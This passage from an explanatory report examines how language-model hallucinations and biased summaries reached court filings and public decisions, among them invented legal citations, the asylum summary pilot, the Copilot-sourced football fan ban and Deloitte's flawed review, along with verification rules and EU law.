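Vaquill found that only 158 of the database's 587 entries listed a monetary sum, with a median of $3,000, and 116 listed a professional sanction.

Penalties in 2026 depended heavily on what lawyers did after they were caught. In February, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer in *Fletcher v. Experian* to pay $2,500. In June, the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before the court for six months. Both courts wrote that candour might have led to a lighter penalty.

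The largest sum, $110,204, came from two orders in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in December 2025 and March 2026. The lawyers had deleted the fake cases from their brief but kept the statements of law that the cases had supposedly supported. The judge called this a coverup. He also permanently dismissed the clients' claims because of their lawyers' mistake.

A typical fine probably doesn't make checking worthwhile by itself. If a brief has a 20% chance of containing an invented case and the court has an even chance of noticing, a $3,000 fine has an expected cost of $300. That might pay for an hour of a lawyer's time, and most of the lawyers paid no fine. Fear of public embarrassment or of losing the case is probably a stronger incentive. Neither fear does much to make self-represented litigants check their citations if they have never heard that a chatbot can invent a case.

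### Who deferred

About three fifths of the American entries involve self-represented litigants, who are not institutions, so those entries show only individual overreliance. A law firm that files an invented case shows institutional deference on a small scale. That deference is unearned, because the lawyer has a duty to read the cases she cites and could have discovered the mistake by trying to.

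Some lawyers thought their citations had already been checked. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes an outside lawyer for the insurer State Farm who believed that her AI tool was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations. Neither was true, and invented cases appeared in eight filings. Others may not have set out to use a language model. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report about a senior prosecutor in England who cited an invented case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search. Two judges called her explanation unsatisfactory.

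The courts mostly did not defer. Because of the inclusion rule for Charlotin's database, nearly every entry is a case in which a court recognised the hallucinated material. Often the opponent had found it first, as in *Mata*. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York mortgage appeal in which the lender's lawyers noticed six cited cases that did not exist. The borrower's lawyer cited more in reply, bringing the total in the appeal papers to 23.

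This check works because the opponent wants to find mistakes and can easily find out that a case is invented. Anyone with access to a good database can look up a citation, whereas subpostmasters had no such way to check Horizon's figures. But the person who made the mistake doesn't have to do the checking. Liu and colleagues point out that if filers don't verify their citations, the work passes to opposing lawyers, clerks and judges, and American judges have complained that they are badly placed to do it.

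### Rulings that relied on invented cases

In some cases the court itself failed to check. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, the trial court relied on nonexistent cases in its order denying a woman's petition to reopen the proceedings. She pointed this out on appeal, and in 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals set the order aside. TechNewsWorld reports that two federal judges withdrew their own AI-assisted opinions after lawyers in the cases found hallucinated citations. These are clear instances of institutional deference, because the courts had ruled before anyone objected.

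It is less clear whether AI caused the errors in a Scottish employment tribunal's December 2025 judgment in *Peggie v. Fife*. After bloggers and online commentators found quotations in the judgment that did not appear in the cases it cited, the tribunal issued a correction. It denied that AI was responsible and blamed correspondence between the judge and a colleague. Charlotin lists the case only as alleged AI use.

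Legal databases have also included fake cases. Judge Castel attached one of the invented *Mata* opinions to his ruling as an example, marked with a warning not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis first loaded the opinion's full text and added links to the cases it cited, some of them also fake. Within days they replaced the text with an image. Only one other court has cited the fake case since, as part of a warning.

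People outside the courts discovered the mistakes in the Georgia order, the federal opinions and the Scottish judgment. An unchallenged ruling that relied on an invented case would look like any other ruling. The risk is probably highest when the losing side has no lawyer or does not appear, because then nobody is paid to look up the winner's citations.

The database can't show how often this happens, because it includes an invented citation only if somebody notices it, the court writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. Its 2,334 entries would be consistent with courts having caught more than three quarters of 3,000 tainted filings, or one in a hundred of 233,400.

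Even the record of published decisions is incomplete. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library found 1,058 American cases in Charlotin's database, while Lexis had attached warnings about suspect citations to 889 decisions and Westlaw to 797. Someone could estimate how many published decisions all three missed by working out how far the lists overlap, but that estimate would not include the filings that nobody caught.

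A better method would be to draw a random sample of briefs and judgments and look up every citation in them. This seems feasible, since Liu and colleagues ran citation-checking software on excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and found more than ten citation errors that the lawyers had made without AI.

### Better models and more cases

Although language models were improving, the number of cases rose steeply in 2025, partly because more people used the models. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law students on summer placements used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. *The New Pro Se* (2026) connects generative AI with a surge in self-represented civil suits in federal courts. Detection probably improved too, because judges and opponents had learned what to look for and had software to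 help them.

The models that most people used also did not improve steadily. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and looked up more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the reference belonged to a different case. The rate fell from about 25% for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a GPT-4o release in 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025.

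An example shows what these rates mean for a lawyer who checks a few citations. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, and each is equally likely to be invented, regardless of whether the others are. The lawyer looks up five. If any are fake, she checks all 20. Otherwise, she files the brief.

| Model | Citations invented | Drafts with at least one fake | Briefs filed with a fake in them |
|---|---|---|---|
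| GPT-3.5 | 25% | 99.7% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 1.23% | 22% | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 74% | 46% |

In this example, a lawyer who spot-checks her citations files twice as many briefs containing a fake with GPT-5.1 as with GPT-3.5, even though GPT-5.1 invents citations about a quarter as often. She is as careful as before, but her spot check works better when there are many mistakes to find. Uncaught errors can therefore rise with a better model even if nobody becomes more complacent, although a model as good as the 2024 release brings them down again. In reality, mistakes probably cluster in certain briefs, so the figures would differ. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases per document, including obscure ones that are harder to verify.

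Some lawyers presumably check less as well. Several have told courts that they lacked the time to check what the AI wrote. They could have given that excuse with any model, so it doesn't show that better models reduced checking. Nobody has measured how much lawyers' checking has changed since 2023.

The number of cases fell in 2026, however. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and he doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem.

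Some of the decline will disappear as late decisions arrive, as happened with the 2025 figures. The latest quarters will gain the most, so the true trend may be flatter. Courts may also be writing fewer decisions about something that no longer surprises them. Even so, the steep rise of 2025 appears to be over, and if use of AI is still growing, the chance that an AI-assisted filing ends up in the database has probably fallen. Sceptics of the widening gap would predict this for the simplest kind of mistake.

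### Real cases, wrongly described

In *Bryan Garner on Words*, Bryan Garner, a writer on legal language, calls *Mata* the easy case because a wholly invented decision is easy to catch. A real case that doesn't support the argument is harder to catch. In 933 of the 2,203 matters that Demir counted, a party had cited a real authority for something that wasn't in it. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation in February that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law.

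Legal research tools also make citation errors. They search a database before answering, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation, so their citations usually point to real sources. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders' views, one defender describes asking the Westlaw and Lexis tools questions such as whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answers sounded reasonable, but the cited cases often did not say what the tools claimed.

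The error rate usually cited for such tools comes from a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers from commercial products. Those products have changed since. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) give newer figures in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, but for systems that researchers built. They combined two search methods with four language models and asked each combination 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation and a national civil code. They counted an answer as hallucinated if the sources contradicted or failed to support at least one of its claims.

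The best combination, which used GPT-5, hallucinated in 20% of its answers about data protection and 8% of those about the civil code. A small Llama model did worst, at 48% and 46%. With the other search method, though, GPT-5 hallucinated in 36% of answers about data protection, compared with GPT-4's 20%, because it made more claims per answer and the sources failed to support a larger share of them. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so current products may do better, but these results give no reason to think the problem had gone away by 2025.

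The hallucination rate is much higher when counted by answer than by claim. The best combination made about 18 claims in each answer about data protection, and only 1.5% of them were hallucinated. A lawyer who pastes a whole answer into a brief faces a one-in-five risk of including a hallucinated claim, even though the risk in any single sentence is small.

Demir tested whether models indicate when they have no suitable authority. A model reads a passage from a court's opinion and picks, from a list, what the cited case decided. He added the option "none of these" to all 5,314 questions and removed the right answer from 1,670. Six language models still picked a wrong case description in 38% to 86% of those 1,670. The most cautious system he tested was a decision model, which gives a probability for each option and writes no prose. It picked a wrong description 30% of the time, but it also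 chose "none of these" for 26% of the questions that did have a right answer, compared with less than 8% for each language model.

He mostly ran small, cheap language models with little or no reasoning, so stronger models might do better. Still, a lawyer who needs support for a weak argument is asking this kind of question, and if the model answers with the closest match, she gets a real case and won't discover that it's the wrong one until she reads it.

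### Verification rules and automatic checks

Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that their authorities exist and are accurately cited. Demir reports that Texas has proposed a similar requirement, that the State Bar of California has proposed making verification part of a lawyer's duty of candour, and that California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI. An interviewee quoted by TechNewsWorld says more than 300 federal judges have adopted orders or local rules on AI in filings. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided against it.

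Lawyers already had a duty to vouch for what they sign, so a certificate mainly reminds them of it. Pfefferkorn expects some to certify that they know AI is unreliable and then file an invented case anyway. A verification rule may help self-represented litigants more, if it tells them how to look up a case. Looking up a case is easy in Canada because a free public database, CanLII, covers the whole country. American litigants often can't check a citation without a commercial subscription.

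The Free Law Project, the American nonprofit where Hicks works, offers a free tool that checks citations against a collection of more than 18 million. It can expose an invented case, but it can't show whether a real case supports the argument. To check that, Hicks recommends reading the case carefully.

Liu and colleagues tested whether AI could take over the reading. They planted errors in excerpts from real briefs, added some false case descriptions written by language models, and let several models search legal databases for up to 30 steps. The table shows how many of the errors GPT-5 found.

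| Error | What exposes it | Share found by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | A lookup | Over 80% |
| Reference belongs to another case | A lookup | Over 80% |
| Altered quotation | The text of the decision | 95% |
| Real case, wrongly described | A reading of the decision | 83% |
| Wrong page number | The official page numbers | 53% |

These results are better than one might expect for misdescribed cases, but about three in five of the passages that GPT-5 flagged were fine. Half of the excerpts from briefs contained a planted error. Errors are rarer in real briefs, so a larger share of the warnings would be false, and a clerk might soon start ignoring them. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code program, raised fewer false alarms (about one in four) but found only 63% of the errors.

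Gaps in the free databases caused some of the false alarms. The test included 132 genuine citations that the Free Law Project's database did not contain. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged 66% of them as fake, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A court that screened filings this way might accuse honest litigants, so a person would need to check each flagged citation. Liu and colleagues recommend wider free access to court decisions, which would help people as well as software.

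Two different models can also check each other. When Demir accepted a language model's answer only if a decision model agreed, the number of wrong citations halved. A person reviewed the remaining questions. Such a system would suit a law firm better than a court, since the firm can correct the brief before anyone else has to read it.

None of these measures covers machine-generated evidence, such as a risk estimate or a reconstruction of an accident. In August 2025 the federal judiciary's rules committee published a draft Rule 707 for public comment. Under the draft, a judge could admit machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness only if it met the reliability standard for expert testimony. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments. It would put the burden of showing reliability on the party relying on the machine, the reverse of the English presumption that computers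 work correctly. But it would not apply to a case that a model invents for a lawyer's brief or a judge's draft, because legal argument is not evidence.

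## Language models in public administration

When an official asks a language model to summarise a claimant's file, usually no opposing lawyer checks the summary for mistakes, so the official or a colleague has to catch them.

### What officials use them for

Three French government inspectorates reviewed the use of AI in the country's public services in *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026). They cite an incomplete official list of 141 AI products in 80 government units. They sort the uses into general tools for summarising and translating, tools for support work such as procurement and legal research, and specialised tools for jobs such as detecting fraud.

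Much of the use is unofficial. In a 2025 survey by an association of senior local government managers, 40% of local authority staff used AI tools without permission. The inspectors suggest that the share could be as high among all public officials, though the survey covered only local authorities. In 2024 the French government announced a standard assistant for all its staff but never delivered it, and 10,000 people are now testing a replacement.

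*The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026), written for the European Commission's research centre, describes interviews with 31 people at eight administrations, including the city of Helsinki, Norway's welfare agency and the Commission. The interviewees used language models mostly to draft emails and briefs, condense long documents and search for information. They said they checked the output and did not treat it as authoritative, but the checking depended largely on personal habit because rules on commercial tools were often missing or unclear. One data scientist reported having become "very dependent on it, more so than I'd like to admit".

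The interviewees had experience with AI projects and were describing their own conduct, so the study can't show how many mistakes they missed. It does explain why restrictions can backfire. Several administrations offered a secure internal assistant with fewer features than commercial ones, which some staff preferred. An agency can log and sample staff use of its own tool but not of personal accounts.

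Agencies also tend to measure speed. Cunéo and colleagues compared 13 foreign administrations and found that most counted time saved, volumes handled and waiting times. In France, an AI search tool helped one public service cut its average response time from 19 days to three, and users were more satisfied. Neither measure shows how many replies were wrong. Shorey (2025), in *AI and Government Workers*, warns that unchecked mistakes in American state and local agencies can lead to misunderstandings and wrongful refusals of benefits.

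### Summaries of care records

Social workers in England describe each older person's needs in writing, and managers use such records when they allocate care. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took 617 of these descriptions from a London council and copied each one, changing only the person's sex. He then had four language models summarise both versions at six lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries. Any consistent difference between the men's and women's summaries had to come from the model.

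Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between the men's and women's summaries. Google's Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health in the men's summaries and 8% more about mental health. It described men as "unable" to do something 373 times and women 276 times. Of its 19 uses of "disabled", 18 were about men. In one pair of summaries, it described the man as having a "complex medical history", no care package and poor mobility, and the woman as independent despite her limitations.

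Gemma seldom made anything up. Rickman checked for 54 medical terms that appeared in a summary but not in the original, and found 18 cases in almost 1.6 million opportunities across all four models. More often, Gemma left out women's problems or described them vaguely. For example, it reduced one woman's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19 to "health complications".

A manager who compared that summary with the record would probably approve it, because it contains nothing false. She would need to see the man's version to notice the problem, and in a real case no such version exists. An agency can find this kind of bias only by testing many summaries together, preferably before it buys the model.

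Rickman did not test whether managers would give women less care as a result, and he expects that meeting the person would partly correct a misleading first impression. The descriptions were no longer than 500 words, and both newer models were small and dated from 2024. Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care* reports Google's reply that Gemma was already in its third generation. The difference between Gemma and Llama 3 is likely to remain relevant after both are replaced, because it shows that two models of similar age and size can treat the same file differently.

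### What a model missed in child welfare files

A large Canadian child welfare agency worried that it was keeping some families under supervision too long, and wanted to know whether a language model could track a family's progress through the caseworkers' notes. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) ran a small version of Llama 3.1 on 6,031 notes from 100 cases. The model summarised each note and then judged, from its own summary, whether the family was working on the goals in its plan. One of the researchers read every note and answered the same question, consulting colleagues at the agency when she was unsure.

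The table shows how the two compared. The last column follows from the error rates that Moon and colleagues report.

| Length of case | Agreement with the human reader | Irrelevant notes that the model labelled as progress | Share of the "progress" labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 145 days | 80% | 27% | 21% |
| 146–232 days | 78% | 32% | 23% |
| 233–387 days | 73% | 47% | 26% |
| 388 days or more | 73% | 38% | 35% |

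In the longest cases, about one "progress" label in three was wrong. Families in these cases often ran into new trouble that the plan didn't cover. For example, a plan might ask a parent to improve contact with a child when the parent is under house arrest and can't visit. A manager who used the labels to pick cases to close would be misled most about the families with the most complicated problems.

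The model also missed 13% to 15% of the relevant notes. In one, the caseworker wrote that a client had been placed on a "Form 1" and was staying in a hospital, which the note identified only by its initials. The model did not recognise this as mental health treatment, as a caseworker would have done at once.

Some of the disagreements were not clear mistakes. One plan required the agency to find a mediator for two separated parents, but the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating between them herself. The agency's own staff saw arguments for and against counting this as progress. Caseworkers would most want help with such questions, and Moon and colleagues conclude that models can't settle them.

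They chose a small model because it could run offline, without sending families' records to an outside company. A larger model would probably make fewer mistakes. But other agencies with confidential files face the same restriction, so the models officials use on the most sensitive cases may lag well behind the best ones.

### The asylum pilot

The UK Home Office tested a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week trials in 2024. Officials with the tool reviewed a transcript 23 minutes (32%) faster than officials without it, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

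Technical specialists checked every summary before any official saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Those cases went ahead without a summary. The Home Office then reviewed a sample of decisions and found that a similar proportion met its standards in both groups.

This result is reassuring about good summaries, but the pilot couldn't measure how often officials accept errors, because they never received the outputs most likely to mislead them. The Home Office could have measured this by leaving some faulty summaries in a set of practice cases and counting how many the officials caught.

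If a specialist needs more than 23 minutes to check a summary against its transcript, the tool uses more staff time than it saves. The evaluation does not report how long this check takes. A department under pressure to cut its backlog would be tempted to drop the check, and then 90 faulty summaries in every thousand would reach officials.

The 11 officials interviewed after the second trial did not think the summaries had influenced their decisions. Six of the 26 people who answered a survey after the first trial were not fully confident in the summaries. Some also complained that the lack of references to the transcript limited how much time the summaries saved. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot simple, so an official who doubts a sentence has to search up to 50 pages for its source.

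The Home Office tested another tool that answers questions about conditions in the applicant's country. Officials still had to open the full policy document. They reported that the tool gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries. It saved 37 minutes per case, more than the summaries did. The two tools did different jobs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that providing references need not reduce the time a tool saves.

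According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the Home Office had not yet put the summary tool into operational use. Norris (2026), a Home Office minister, stressed in another answer in April that officials can't use it to decide a claim. EIN, an immigration law service, describes a legal opinion warning that the tools may filter out crucial information, and that asylum seekers neither see the output nor learn that the Home Office is using AI on their application.

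### Why a summary carries authority

An official who doubts a fraud score can open the file and form her own opinion. When a language model summarizes the file, she may form that opinion from the summary alone. This doesn't feel like deference, because she weighs the facts and writes the decision herself. It won't show up in override rates either, since the summary contains no recommendation for her to reject.

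Let $r$ be the chance that she reads the part of the source that the summary got wrong or left out, and $n$ the chance that she then notices the problem. The error acceptance rate is

$$a = 1 - rn$$

If officials go back to the relevant pages in half of all cases and notice four out of five faults when they do, then $a$, the share of faults they miss, is 60%. If the Home Office dropped its specialist check and 90 summaries per thousand were faulty, officials would use 54 of them in decisions without noticing the fault, though not all 54 would change the result.

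With a false statement, $r$ may be fairly high, because something in the summary can look odd or contradict what the applicant said. An omission gives the reader no such reason to check. Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, objects to the asylum tool, arguing that summarising always involves choosing what to leave out.

Officials have always relied on summaries by colleagues, and Rickman points out that some care records span decades, so nobody can read them in full. Some people have come to avoidable harm because care workers didn't know about something in the record. An official who reads a decent summary will make fewer mistakes than one who reads nothing. Deferring to the summary can therefore be sensible, but the agency can't then claim that an official who has read one page about a file has considered all of it.

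### An invented football match

The fullest official record of a language model's mistakes reaching a public decision concerns a ban on visiting fans at a football match. The Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv was due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. On 16 October the city council's safety advisory group, which includes police and councillors, decided that no Maccabi fans should attend. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, finds that West Midlands Police were the main driver of the decision. Accounts of disorder at Maccabi's match in Amsterdam a year earlier had alarmed the force.

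Some of those accounts came from Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built on language models, which the force had not authorised for this use. On 10 October, after the group's chair asked for a clearer rationale, a senior officer sent a letter with several questionable claims about Amsterdam, some of which came from an AI search, according to the committee. It included the claim that people "were thrown into the river". Dutch police told inspectors that one person, a Maccabi supporter, had gone into a canal, apparently pushed by a pro-Palestinian group. On 24 October the force gave the advisory group a longer report, which listed Maccabi's last match in Britain as one against West Ham in November 2023 that never took place.

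The force has a unit that validates intelligence, but some of the material in the report never went through it. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, also notes in his letter *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that the officer in charge of intelligence took no part in preparing the report. The advisory group could also have checked the material, since the events in Amsterdam were on public record. Instead, it accepted the recommendation and asked for further justification afterwards.

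The Sunday Times questioned the report in late November after speaking to the Dutch police. On 1 December MPs asked the chief constable about the West Ham match, and he blamed "social media scraping". On 6 January he told them that his force did not use AI and that the reference to the match had come from a Google search. Six days later he wrote to admit that it had come from Copilot.

By then the match was over, so nobody could reverse the ban. The force reportedly suspended Copilot (OECD, *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology*, 2026). In August the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating five people. They included the chief constable, who had already left, and a staff member who had allegedly taken inaccurate information from AI searches and done nothing to keep it out of the briefings.

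### Whether fluency was to blame

Copilot's mistakes do not explain the ban very well. The invented match appeared eight days after the group's decision, so at most it helped keep the ban in place when the group reconsidered it on 24 October. The earlier letter matters more, because commanders had its claims in mind when they made their recommendation. But on 8 October the police had already suggested reviewing whether away fans should attend, and they did not repeat the false claims in their spoken briefing on 16 October.

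Cooke blames confirmation bias, meaning that the force favoured evidence for the view it already held. He lists eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October and, in his letter, traces only the West Ham match to Copilot. The officers made other mistakes without using Copilot. They wrote that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers in Amsterdam, but the Dutch said they had deployed 1,200 there and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. An officer threw away his handwritten notes of the call with the Dutch police. A statement to the Commons, published by Parallel Parliament (2026), adds that the force did not ask the police in Greece, Ukraine or Denmark, where Maccabi's more recent matches had gone more peacefully.

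Fluency probably played a part, though a smaller one. Like the invented court cases, the West Ham match would not have turned up in an ordinary search. The claim also gained authority as people passed it on. A staff member took it from Copilot, a commander put it in a police report, and the advisory group received it as police intelligence. The group's members were deferring to the police and did not know that a language model was involved.

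In July 2025 the Australian government published a review, bought from the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000, of a computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte and the department that commissioned the review should both have caught these errors before publication. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a language model and kept the same recommendations. Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee.

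The department presumably trusted the review because Deloitte had written it. The original version didn't mention AI, so AI's reputation could not have swayed its readers. Fluency may still have helped by making invented references look like the product of real research. Saving money is a plausible motive for using a language model, since it can produce footnotes much faster than a consultant can read the sources.

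In the United States, policy aims explain more. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds research and museums, cancelled more than 1,400 grants. Court filings showed that staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had given ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked whether each one related to diversity, equity and inclusion. They told it to start with yes or no and use fewer than 120 characters. ChatGPT answered yes for a museum's new heating and ventilation system. The endowment's own staff had assessed the full applications and could have quickly corrected that. Grant holders sued, and in July 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked some of the cancellations on free-speech grounds.

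An answer of 120 characters is barely longer than a fraud flag, so the AI's fluency can't have won the staff over. They were using it as if it were crude software. They wanted to cancel grants quickly, and a system that readily returned a yes suited them. A keyword search for "diversity" would probably have led them to cancel many of the same grants, although perhaps not the one for a ventilation system.

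The three cases came to light because a newspaper, an academic or a court looked into them, so they are weak evidence of how often officials accept a model's mistakes in routine work that neither the press nor lawyers examine. Haste may matter more in such work. In Birmingham, the advisory group brought its meeting forward at Aston Villa's request, which left the police less time to consult local Jewish representatives, but Cooke thinks the police had missed earlier chances to do so.

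### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include decisions authorised by national law that protects the people affected. The rule covers any automated processing, from simple scoring programs to language models.

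For years an organisation could argue that the rule on automated decisions did not apply if a person signed the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that argument in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores, had argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. Whether the rule applies therefore depends on how far the human defers to the score. By this standard, the Polish profiles that counsellors almost never changed would be hard to describe as mere advice.

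The ruling is harder to apply to summaries. A credit score predicts something about a person and points towards an outcome, while a summary does neither, even if the official relies on it completely. A court could still extend the reasoning, because an official who has read nothing else draws on the summary about as strongly as anyone can. Or it might hold that preparing information for a human decision is different from making the decision.

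Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Those people must also be able to disregard or reverse the output. Cunéo and colleagues expect that a large share of the systems French agencies are likely to use will count as high-risk, particularly in areas such as social benefits.

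The trial with trained doctors in Pakistan suggested, however, that awareness is a weak safeguard. The Act also exempts some systems that only perform a preparatory task, if they don't profile people. A developer could claim this exemption for a tool that summarises files, even though the official may know nothing about the case beyond the summary.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for these duties in uses such as benefits and asylum. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest and rewording Article 22 of the GDPR. Mikalef and colleagues found that uncertainty about the existing rules was already making administrations cautious. One senior manager recalled that at first nobody knew how the GDPR applied to language models.

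None of this binds the Home Office or West Midlands Police, because Britain has left the EU. Britain's version of Article 22, which Parliament loosened in 2025, depends on whether a human was meaningfully involved in the decision. The Home Office says its tool can't decide a claim, but this doesn't establish how much of the transcript the official has read.

### Distrusted by name

English courts presumed that Horizon was working properly, but language models are treated with suspicion. Cunéo and colleagues argue that AI calls for more vigilance than software with fixed rules, because it generates its own content. The AI Act similarly largely excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, so it might well not have covered MiDAS, despite that system's record.

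The chief constable's answers to MPs illustrate how strong suspicion of AI has become. He denied using it and blamed a Google search instead, although a wrong claim from Google is no better. In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's study, Dutch civil servants gave an algorithm no more credit than a human expert, which also suggests that officials don't automatically defer to machines.

But people can distrust a text for being AI-generated only if they know that AI was used. The advisory group in Birmingham did not know that Copilot had supplied some of the claims, and Deloitte's original report did not mention a language model. If two fifths of staff in French local authorities use AI without permission, they have good reason to hide it, and more so as suspicion of AI grows. The person who receives their memo will then trust it as much as any other memo from a colleague.
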